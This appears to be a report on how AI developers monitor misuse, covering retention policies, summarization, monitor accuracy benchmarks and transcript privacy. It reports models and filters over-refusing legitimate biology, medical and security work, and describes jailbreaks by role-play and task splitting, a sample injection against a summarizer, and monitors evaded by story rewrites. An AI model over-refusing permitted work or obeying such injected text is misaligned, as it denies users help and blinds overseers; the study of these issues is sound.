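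Another response is to switch to a less capable model. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Switching is on by default. According to Anthropic, if a user turns it off, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can then edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

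Because a false alarm does less harm to the user under this arrangement, a developer can set a stricter threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company acknowledges that it expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but argues that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually stay with Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists cannot yet rely on the stronger model.

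Switching also makes it harder for users, even professional testers, to tell which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 after its launch because the system refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

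OpenAI's monitor for agents can pause or end a conversation. In some products, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. A task run through the API cannot resume once it is stopped. OpenAI expects its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Checking without keeping the text

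None of these live checks requires keeping the conversation afterward, because the classifier can score it while the server is holding it for the model. Anthropic's probe carries only the running average of its scores from one token to the next. The same kind of switching operates on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic lists as compatible with zero data retention.

A monitor that stores nothing cannot compare separate conversations or accounts, and it may not be able to connect the parts of one task. Some businesses send requests to OpenAI without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's monitor for agents still checks each request and can send an alert, but it cannot link the requests into one task or pause the task automatically.

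Mistakes are also harder to explain and correct once the text is gone. OpenAI says its zero-retention commitments sometimes prevent it from explaining in detail to customers why its monitor for agents paused or ended a conversation. A later section examines some newer designs that try to compare requests without giving the developer readable transcripts.

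## How are stored conversations searched and reviewed afterwards?

Reviewing stored conversations is slower than live monitoring, but it lets the developer compare weeks of activity. The developer stores transcripts, and software scores them for signs of abuse. Language models can then summarize long or numerous sessions, and investigators look for accounts that belong to the same operator. If the activity still looks suspicious, a person may read some of the text. The developer can respond by warning the user, closing the account, retraining its classifiers or publishing a report.

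### What developers store

Anthropic automatically deletes the stored text when the 30-day minimum for Covered Models ends, unless the text is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Text retained on Google Cloud or Amazon Bedrock stays with the cloud provider.

The 30-day limit on OpenAI's API logs has exceptions too. OpenAI may keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if the company considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

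How much Microsoft stores is less clear. Agustinmantaras (2025) wrote in *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service*, on the company's Foundry blog, that the system may capture a sample of a customer's prompts and replies if its algorithms flag a possible violation. Four days later, in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Simon (2025) asked on Microsoft's help forum about a sentence that had been removed from the company's privacy page. The older version stated that Azure stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. A Microsoft employee replied that the service still retained prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and did not say that this applied only to flagged text. Microsoft's later data-privacy document describes a store for human review but gives no number of days.

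If the developer stores only flagged samples instead of every conversation, a later search for a newly discovered jailbreak covers only text that already looked suspicious. Keeping only samples is better for most customers' privacy, because unflagged text isn't stored.

### Scoring a customer's behaviour

Microsoft's abuse monitoring scores patterns of use as well as individual prompts. According to Microsoft, classifiers first look for harmful text and images in prompts and replies and give each a severity level. The system then considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score because they suggest intent, so a month of attempts to get around the same refusal should count for much more than one violent prompt.

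Microsoft added AI review of flagged samples to its documentation in November 2024. The monitoring system stores text for human review but not the text that the AI model checks.

Scores leave out much of what happened in a conversation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems Anthropic met when it launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, in October 2024. The first was activity harmful only in bulk. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one click at a time cannot distinguish between the two.

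The second problem was harm that nobody had anticipated. Classifiers usually look for a list of specific harms, so people could find other harms only by reading conversations that no classifier had flagged. Anthropic considered reading them impractical at its scale and a potential threat to privacy.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's answer was hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarizes single interactions and then summarizes the summaries. It works alongside ordinary classifiers and has four steps:

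1. A model reads one prompt and its reply, which may include screenshots and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted, any real-world results, and details such as the languages used.
2. The system gathers up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user. A model turns them into a report on the kinds of work the user does and any potential harms, with references to representative interactions.
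3. The model's instructions define several levels of harm, with examples of each. It assigns a level, which the system uses to decide what a person should review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions that it cites, plus a random sample of others.

Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. Together they come to 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would reduce the total to 90,000. Each summary might record only that Claude clicked an advertisement, but the report on all 300 could show that the user never did anything else.

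The random sample in the last step protects against a biased selection. The model picks the interactions that support its report, so a reviewer who read only those might repeat any mistake it made.

Anthropic also tells the model to flag obviously harmful activity that is not on its list. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions for computer use had not covered. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful use Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

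To test the first step, Anthropic staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original text. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. These figures include summaries with minor flaws. At the 96% rate, about 12 of the 300 summaries in the example would be too inaccurate to rely on. A click farm would still be visible because it repeats the same action hundreds of times, but a single attempt to buy a dangerous chemical could be missed if its summary left out the purchase.

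User-level reports are harder to check because they contain more interpretation. Sumers and colleagues found them "highly reliable" in practice. They also compared the harm ratings with reviewers' decisions and adjusted the instructions to improve the results, but did not publish the error rates. They describe the method as early research.

The summarizer is open to attack because it reads text that the user controls. For example, an attacker could write a message telling the summarizer to describe everything as routine software testing. Anthropic keeps the summarizer's exact instructions secret to reduce this risk.

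Hierarchical summarization means that people read less of what users write, but software still reads all of it. It also produces something that did not exist before, a short report on what a particular person has been doing. Someone who wanted to pry could learn more from that report in a minute than from an hour with the raw transcripts. Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original text, and only its Safeguards team uses the system. (Clio, another Anthropic tool, looks for broad patterns across many users.)

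### Linking accounts

Someone who uses five accounts may be the subject of five separate reports, so investigators have to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of accounts whose operators the company suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data extortion. The operators used different tools and working methods, but Anthropic concluded from their similar approaches and aims that they were part of one operation.

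That kind of link is a matter of judgement, because unrelated criminals can copy the same successful method. Outside evidence may help. In a separate espionage case, Anthropic compared its findings with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, and found them consistent.

Attackers sometimes misuse accounts that belong to honest customers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole several API keys, the credentials a company's software uses to access an AI model, and used one for about three weeks. They attacked a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an earlier attack on a nonprofit. An investigator who started at the end of that period with only one week of stored text would have missed the first two weeks, and perhaps some of the victims.

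The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved misuse of Fable or Mythos, the models subject to compulsory 30-day retention. Anthropic therefore caught nearly all of these operators without the compulsory rule, although it already stored text from customers who did not have zero data retention. The cases support keeping some transcripts, but they are little help in judging what compulsory retention has achieved.

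### Who may read a stored transcript

Anthropic's staff cannot read Covered Model transcripts by default, and a tamper-proof log records each time an approved reviewer opens one. Anthropic gives an automated flag as one example of a reason for access, so there may be other reasons.

Someone who checks the log can discover that an approved reviewer opened a transcript for a bad reason, but the log cannot prevent it. Eligible businesses can get audit logs of access to their data, so people outside Anthropic can do some of the checking. These businesses can also use their own encryption keys.

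Flagged conversations are exempt from automatic deletion, so a false positive can expose a harmless conversation to a reviewer and keep it in storage longer.

In July 2026, the help page referred readers to a technical white paper for a fuller account of the threats to retained data and the controls against them. The reference pointed to Anthropic's Trust Center, the site where the company publishes its security documents. By October, Anthropic had removed the reference, and the page now has only the brief description of reviewers, logs and deletion.

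Microsoft says a person may review prompts and replies if the automated review is unavailable or is not confident enough in a complex case. The reviewer must be an authorized employee, work from a specially secured computer and get a team manager's approval. Reviewers retrieve individual prompts and replies by request number, which makes it harder to browse a customer's traffic. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there.

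OpenAI limits how long it keeps its default API logs, but its description of them does not specify who may read them. It gives more detail about business customers who are normally exempt from storage. OpenAI can withdraw that exemption for particular models after giving written notice. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's text in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, it may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

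People also review some ChatGPT conversations. According to Gizmodo, these include conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm others, and reviewers can report an imminent threat to the police.

| Service | Retention period | Human access | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days; longer for flagged text, investigations or legal duties | Approved reviewers, with a record of every access | Temporary zero data retention for some eligible businesses |
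| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days by default; longer for legal duties or to prevent harm | Not specified for default logs; flagged text under Safety Retention; none under Private Retention unless the law requires it | Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, with OpenAI's approval; OpenAI still keeps possible child sexual abuse images for manual review |
| Microsoft, Foundry | Not stated in the data-privacy document; up to 30 days according to an employee in February 2025 | Authorized employees, for flagged text or text that is part of a suspicious pattern | Modified abuse monitoring, with Microsoft's approval: no storage for human review, but automated checks may continue |

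Microsoft's exemption is open only to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. A small firm with confidential files may therefore have no way to opt out. Customers who get the exemption can confirm it in their Azure settings, where "ContentLogging" should read "false".

The exemption also removes a safeguard for the customer, because Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. A hospital or law firm might then have to choose between letting outside reviewers read its prompts and risking its access to the service.

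### What a developer does with the findings

Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. If a business's own users caused the problem, the business can use this time to find and block them. If the customer doesn't explain or fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

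Anthropic issues warnings and bans. Between March 2025 and March 2026 it banned at least 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks, and it later studied them as a group. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations, and it wrote a summary of each one's activity. It used the results of the study to update Claude's classifiers and extend its probes to more signs of high-risk behaviour. Live monitors can then block tricks that investigators found in old transcripts.

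The number of bans doesn't measure how common such misuse is or how much of it Anthropic missed, and OpenAI's count has the same limits. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including networks involved in scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns.

Both companies publish some of their cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covered a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. These reports can help other developers recognize the same methods on their own services. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its 2026 selection shows the most notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse.

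### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the few accounts in which a developer describes a case from detection to response. It covers the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, in which the work was split across sessions, and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The campaign had about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

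The operators pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. The story was plausible because security companies hire people to break into their clients' systems with permission. In its shorter account of the case, Anthropic counts both this story and the splitting of the work into small tasks as jailbreaking.

The false story worked long enough for the group to launch its attacks. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) Investigators concluded from the speed and volume of activity that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They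 also saw a large mismatch between the data going into Claude and the text coming out, which suggested that it was sorting stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

A developer could measure request rates and the sizes of inputs and outputs without keeping the text, but investigators would probably have needed the text to find out which organizations the group had attacked and what it had taken. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

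By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. In those attacks, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, extracted private data and created hidden accounts for later access. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. If so, banning the Claude accounts would not have removed the intruders from the victims' systems.

Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went undetected. Claude kept track of work in sessions that spanned several days, but individual thefts were much faster. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and a human operator took five to twenty minutes to check the results and approve what to take, so even a reviewer who looked at the account the next morning could have been too late.

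Claude's errors also hindered the group. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The account comes from Anthropic alone. The company could see only how the group used Claude, and its report does not name the victims or reproduce the conversations. The account is good evidence that a long, fast operation can stand out in a developer's records, but it cannot show whether a slower group with fewer targets would have done so.

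After the investigation, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. But in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that every class of attacker it had investigated was now using a method similar to the attackers' in this case, and that publicly available software reproduced much of that method.

### Where later review helps and where it comes too late

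Unlike a live monitor, later reviewers can spend days on a case, read the start of a conversation knowing how it ended, and ask a customer for an explanation before closing an account. They may also be able to identify victims. A company that learns about a break-in can change its passwords, look for hidden accounts and warn its own customers, which may prevent further thefts.

The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report leave little time for reviewing stored conversations. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. The victims could cancel those tokens once they knew about the theft.

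Other losses are permanent. The espionage operation that Anthropic linked to Russia took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa, and closing an account does not recover the records. If a model has already explained how to make a weapon, the developer can ban the user and train a classifier to block the next request, but the user still has the instructions.

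## How often are monitors right, and how many innocent conversations do they flag?

A developer can make almost any monitor catch more jailbreaks by accepting more false alarms, so describing its accuracy takes more than one number. Recall is the share of real jailbreaks that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Some papers, including *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate, which is 100% minus recall. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation also needs to know the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right.

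### AUC and F1

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still be unusable. For example, a monitor might give the top score to every harmful conversation and to 5% of the harmless ones, and low scores to the rest. Its AUC would be 0.975, but any threshold that catches a jailbreak would also flag 5% of harmless conversations. On a service with 10 million conversations, that is about 500,000 false alarms.

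F1, which combines recall and precision into one score, can also mislead. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests how well language models detect employees who misuse their access to a company's systems. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts, but before reaching them, DeepSeek flagged three people for closer examination and Llama flagged forty-one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

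Jailbreaks are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10 million conversations are jailbreaks, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 90 jailbreaks and about 10,000 innocent conversations. Fewer than 1% of the conversations it flagged would be jailbreaks.

The general formula is

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the base rate, the share of conversations that are jailbreaks. In the example p is 0.00001. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict an agent's misbehaviour, assumes a base rate of 8% when it reports precision. At that rate, about 99% of the same monitor's flags would be right.

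A developer cannot know the true rate of jailbreaks, because it can count only the ones it finds. But over a wide range of possible rates, most flagged conversations would be innocent. If the 10 million conversations included 1,000 jailbreaks instead of 100, still only about 8% of those flagged would be jailbreaks.

Developers can improve precision by running a second, more careful monitor on the flagged conversations. If it keeps 90% of the real jailbreaks and 1% of the false alarms, the ratio of real jailbreaks to false alarms rises 90-fold.

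| | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With the second monitor | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| With a weaker second monitor that keeps 10% of the false cases | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

The last row may be closer to what happens in practice. The first monitor has already wrongly flagged every harmless conversation that reaches the second, and monitors trained on similar examples may make similar mistakes.

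The second monitor greatly reduces how much private text people read. If reviewers opened every flag from the first monitor and spent five minutes on each, they would need about 840 hours and would read some 10,000 harmless conversations. With the better second monitor, they would read 181 conversations in about 15 hours, 100 of them harmless. However, nine more jailbreaks would be missed, bringing the total to 19.

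On average, a human reviewer would then read one harmless conversation in 100,000. The risk is higher for users whose conversations resemble misuse. If the first monitor flagged 5% of a toxicologist's conversations and the second kept 1% of those, a reviewer would read one in 2,000 of the toxicologist's conversations.

### The Oxford misuse-monitoring benchmark

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested both whether monitors flag misuse by agents and whether they flag it at the right moment. Their benchmark has 6,219 transcripts:

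- 1,165 tasks split into requests, of which 582 are harmful
- 582 versions of the harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in
- 1,644 versions of harmful tasks in which the agent refuses partway through
- 2,828 tasks in which the agent meets a planted instruction, which it follows in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947

The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used a prompt or set of prompts to have general language models rate how suspicious a conversation was after each message they checked. The other three used safety classifiers. Two ran Llama Guard 4, each with its own set of rules, and one ran Qwen3Guard.

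In the benchmark, a monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In the password theft described earlier, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window is ten messages long for split tasks and two for planted instructions.

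The table gives results for four of the prompted monitors, all running on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. "Caught" is recall with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. "On time" is the share of harmful transcripts first flagged inside the window, with the same limit on false positives. The two columns may use different thresholds, because the researchers chose the best one for each measure.

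| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Caught | On time | Planted instructions: AUC | Caught | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message; judges the action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation; judges its overall purpose | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation; judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
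| Quotes picked from the conversation; judges the agent | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the conversation's overall purpose did badly on planted instructions because it gave the top score to 63% of the transcripts in which the agent had ignored the instruction. The safety classifiers also did worse on planted instructions, with Llama Guard 4 falling from 0.91 to 0.80 and Qwen3Guard from 0.90 to 0.63, probably because none of their harm categories covers an agent that follows a stranger's instructions.

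On split tasks, the best monitor was on time in only half of the harmful transcripts, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the on-time share fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or looking for a target's login details. These steps are labeled, by design, as coming before the window. Two other flags were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis. The timing scores are therefore low partly because of where the labels start the window. Early flags can still cause trouble on a real service. A company that trains its staff to recognize phishing also drafts fake emails, and at that point a monitor may have little evidence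 to distinguish the company from a thief.

The 10% false-positive limit is far too high for a deployed service, because it would allow a million false alarms in 10 million harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues chose it because most of the monitors had a usable threshold at that level. They tested the three main prompts on Gemma against two kinds of attack, and at a 2% limit, five of the six tests had no usable threshold because too many harmless transcripts had received the highest scores.

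These rates do not carry over directly to ordinary traffic. The benchmark's harmless tasks resemble its harmful ones, so monitors probably flag them more often than they would flag requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets. In the live test described earlier, Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real requests. The benchmark is too small to show how its monitors would perform at that rate, because 0.05% of the 525 harmless transcripts in the split-task test is less than one transcript.

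Monitors also raise false alarms when the agent refuses a harmful task. In one version of the tasks, the agent refuses as soon as the next step would be harmful, so no harm occurs. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models. The monitor that judged the conversation's purpose flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models that had a usable threshold, and it usually gave the refusal a very high score. When the agent refuses, it often explains that the task looks like fraud, and the monitor apparently treats this explanation as evidence of fraud. If so, the monitor may also be more likely to flag users whose legitimate requests the model wrongly refuses.

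The benchmark has other limits. Gemma wrote every transcript's ending and invented the tool results. The researchers got broadly similar results when they tried the main prompts on other models, which suggests that the findings do not depend on using Gemma as the monitor. But Gemma's writing may still contain clues that real conversations lack. For the split tasks, Claude Opus 5, another language model, marked the message where the harm began. A second model checked 40 transcripts and chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. The benchmark also does not cover ordinary jailbreaks, which Pramod and colleagues leave to future work.

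### Does more text make a monitor more accurate?

Reading more text usually helps a monitor when the harm is spread over several messages. The fairest comparison in the Oxford tests is between the two monitors that judged the agent's latest action. With Gemma, reading the whole conversation instead of one message raised AUC from 0.904 to 0.952 on split tasks and from 0.921 to 0.985 on planted instructions. With Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model tested, it lowered AUC on planted instructions from 0.85 to 0.81, so small monitors may be less accurate on long conversations.

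How well a monitor performs can depend more on what it has to judge than on how much it reads. The single-message monitor, which judged the action, did far better on planted instructions than the monitor that read everything and judged the overall purpose.

A monitor that judges from selected quotes can work about as well as one that reads the full text. In the quote-based monitor, one model call picks at least five quotes that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and a second call receives only those quotes and the user's first message. This monitor matched the full-text one on AUC and had the best timing on split tasks. Pramod and colleagues adapted it from work by Arike and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors often do better when given less information. The first call still has to read the whole conversation, but a human reviewer could perhaps start with the quotes and open the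 transcript only if the quotes were not enough.

Longer conversations give a monitor more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has about a 5% chance of at least one flag. Errors within one conversation are probably related, so the true figure would differ. Still, a false-positive rate can look much lower when measured per message than per conversation.

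Asking monitors to reason step by step did not reliably help either. Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and its AUC on split tasks rose by 0.01 to 0.04. Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, wrote 38 to 113 times as much and did slightly worse.

### Whose harmless requests trigger the safeguards?

Security and biology researchers use many of the same words as people planning attacks. Most of the evidence on these researchers is about how often their requests are refused. Refusals can come from the model's own training or from a separate monitor, so they are an imperfect guide to how often monitors flag their conversations.

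*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending live computer systems in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. The models refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system against attack and none of those about analysing logs.

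Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who did not. Attackers often make the same claim, so the models may have learned to treat it as a warning sign. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker and someone responding to an attack can submit the same malicious code, so a filter that checks only the code cannot distinguish between them. It also notes that the competition study has not been peer reviewed. That study measured refusals by the models themselves, and newer models may behave differently.

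*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about developers' filters in biology. The study gave agents 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein described in an attached file, and only someone who examined the file would find that the protein was toxic.

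Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from the developer's filter, which blocked the task before the model could process it. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%.

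The test was designed to be difficult for a filter that reacts to words. Routine tasks often contained alarming terms, while the hazardous ones were written to avoid them. The results therefore do not measure how often an average biologist is blocked, but they show that a strict filter can stop a lot of legitimate work and still miss a hazard in an attached file.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Fable 5 also refused 17.4% of questions from a medical licensing exam and 20% of questions about published medical research. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest a diagnosis for a rare disease, and 91% of those after the researchers reworded them more neutrally.

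Many of the exam questions Fable 5 refused were easy. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. The refusals usually had a stop code and often no text, which suggests that something outside the model blocked the answers, but the researchers could not see which safeguard was responsible. The tests came before Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, so current refusal rates are probably lower.

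Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An average of 5% could mean that every user is blocked occasionally, or that one user in twenty is blocked every time. The biomedical results suggest that people in some professions are blocked far more often than average.

In Google's tests, monitors missed many attacks that a model had rewritten as stories. Making a monitor stricter about stories would catch more of these attacks, but would probably also flag more novelists who write about murder or bomb plots. People who write in other languages could face higher error rates if a monitor was trained mostly on English examples. If most conversations were in English, an overall false-positive rate would hide this, so developers would need to measure the rate for each language separately.

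Catching more misuse tends to mean rejecting more harmless requests. *BioTIER* (2026) cites OR-Bench, a test of 32 language models in which the models that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. At least some of these wrongful refusals seem avoidable, though. *BioTIER* also cites FalseReject, which trained models to reason about requests in a structured way and reduced wrongful refusals without making the models less safe.

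### What can a wrongly flagged user do?

Users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (June 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejects a request or passes it to a weaker model over national-security concerns. A user who is told can reword the question or use another model, though a monitor that checks for repeated attempts may treat the rewording as suspicious.

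People whose accounts Anthropic bans can appeal. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals. About 3% of bans led to an appeal, and about 4% of appeals succeeded. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals, so about 5% of bans led to an appeal.

The successful appeals amount to about 0.14% of the bans in late 2024, but that is not the error rate. The figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, and many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing. Some innocent users probably never appealed, and Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals.

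Ban and appeal figures also leave out most false alarms. If a reviewer reads a flagged conversation and finds nothing wrong, the user has no decision to appeal and may never learn that someone read it. A developer could publish the number of conversations its staff open and the share that turn out to be harmless, which would let outsiders estimate the monitor's precision and how much it intrudes on users' privacy.

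Business customers may have more chance to respond before they lose access. Microsoft, for example, emails them about confirmed abuse. If the customer holds the logs, it can also check a flag against the original conversation.

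## What does a stored transcript expose, and who can obtain it?

How much a false alarm harms a user depends on what the conversation contains. People give chatbots medical results, salary details, messages from relatives and their employer's code, because they can't get useful help without sharing the details. Once a developer has stored the text, people the user never had in mind can obtain it, such as lawyers in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the user.

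### What people write to chatbots

*Trust No Bot*, an early analysis by Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat's users got free access in return for sharing their chats. A detection tool found names, organizations or other identifying details in more than 70% of the 5,000 conversations. When the researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, label the chats by subject, it marked almost 15% as touching on a sensitive subject that such tools do not look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

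The 70% figure may be too high, because the tool also counted the names of fictional characters. But some details were plainly real. One user typed in a passport number, and others pasted private messages and work emails word for word. About half of the translation requests contained identifying details. The tool also marked some strings as bank account numbers. The researchers found that none were, but most were API tokens, which work like passwords between programs.

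Newer studies use chat histories that people downloaded from ChatGPT and donated. The donors wrote most of these chats without expecting researchers to read them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 users in the United States and four European countries who were paid for their histories. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) covers donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examines the same donors' chats for health information, so its results are not an independent check on Zaman and Garimella's.

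| Study | Sample | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 WildChat conversations | Identifying details, real or fictional, in more than 70%; another sensitive subject in almost 15% |
| Karnam and colleagues | 138,000 conversations (825,000 exchanges) from 300 users | Personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of exchanges |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million messages from more than 1,000 users | Personal information in 34.5% of messages |
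| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users | Health information in 21% of conversations |

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The health study, for example, included diet, sleep and exercise as well as illness. It rated 3.62% of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk because they involved stigmatized conditions, direct identifiers or precise locations. All four studies used language models or other software to label the text, and none used a random sample of users. Karnam's team accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, who may confide more than occasional users do.

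Details about work and education made up a quarter of the personal information that Zaman and Garimella found. Habits, moods and locations came next, and financial details accounted for about 6%. Almost 2% of the flagged messages, or about 8,000, contained account credentials, which a thief could use immediately without knowing anything else about the person.

Much of the text in a transcript is about people other than the user. In Karnam's sample, information about family and friends was almost as common as information about places. More than half of the conversations about drafting emails or looking for a job contained personal data. Someone who asks for help with a difficult email usually has to explain who it is for and what went wrong, and the recipient has no say in whether a developer stores that information.

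The share of participants who revealed something personal also rose, from between 60% and 70% early in the dataset to more than 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024.

None of these studies covers coding agents, whose transcripts can contain far more. An agent may open dozens of files to fix one bug, so a few days of work could put much of a company's source code into the chatbot developer's storage, along with any passwords programmers left in the files.

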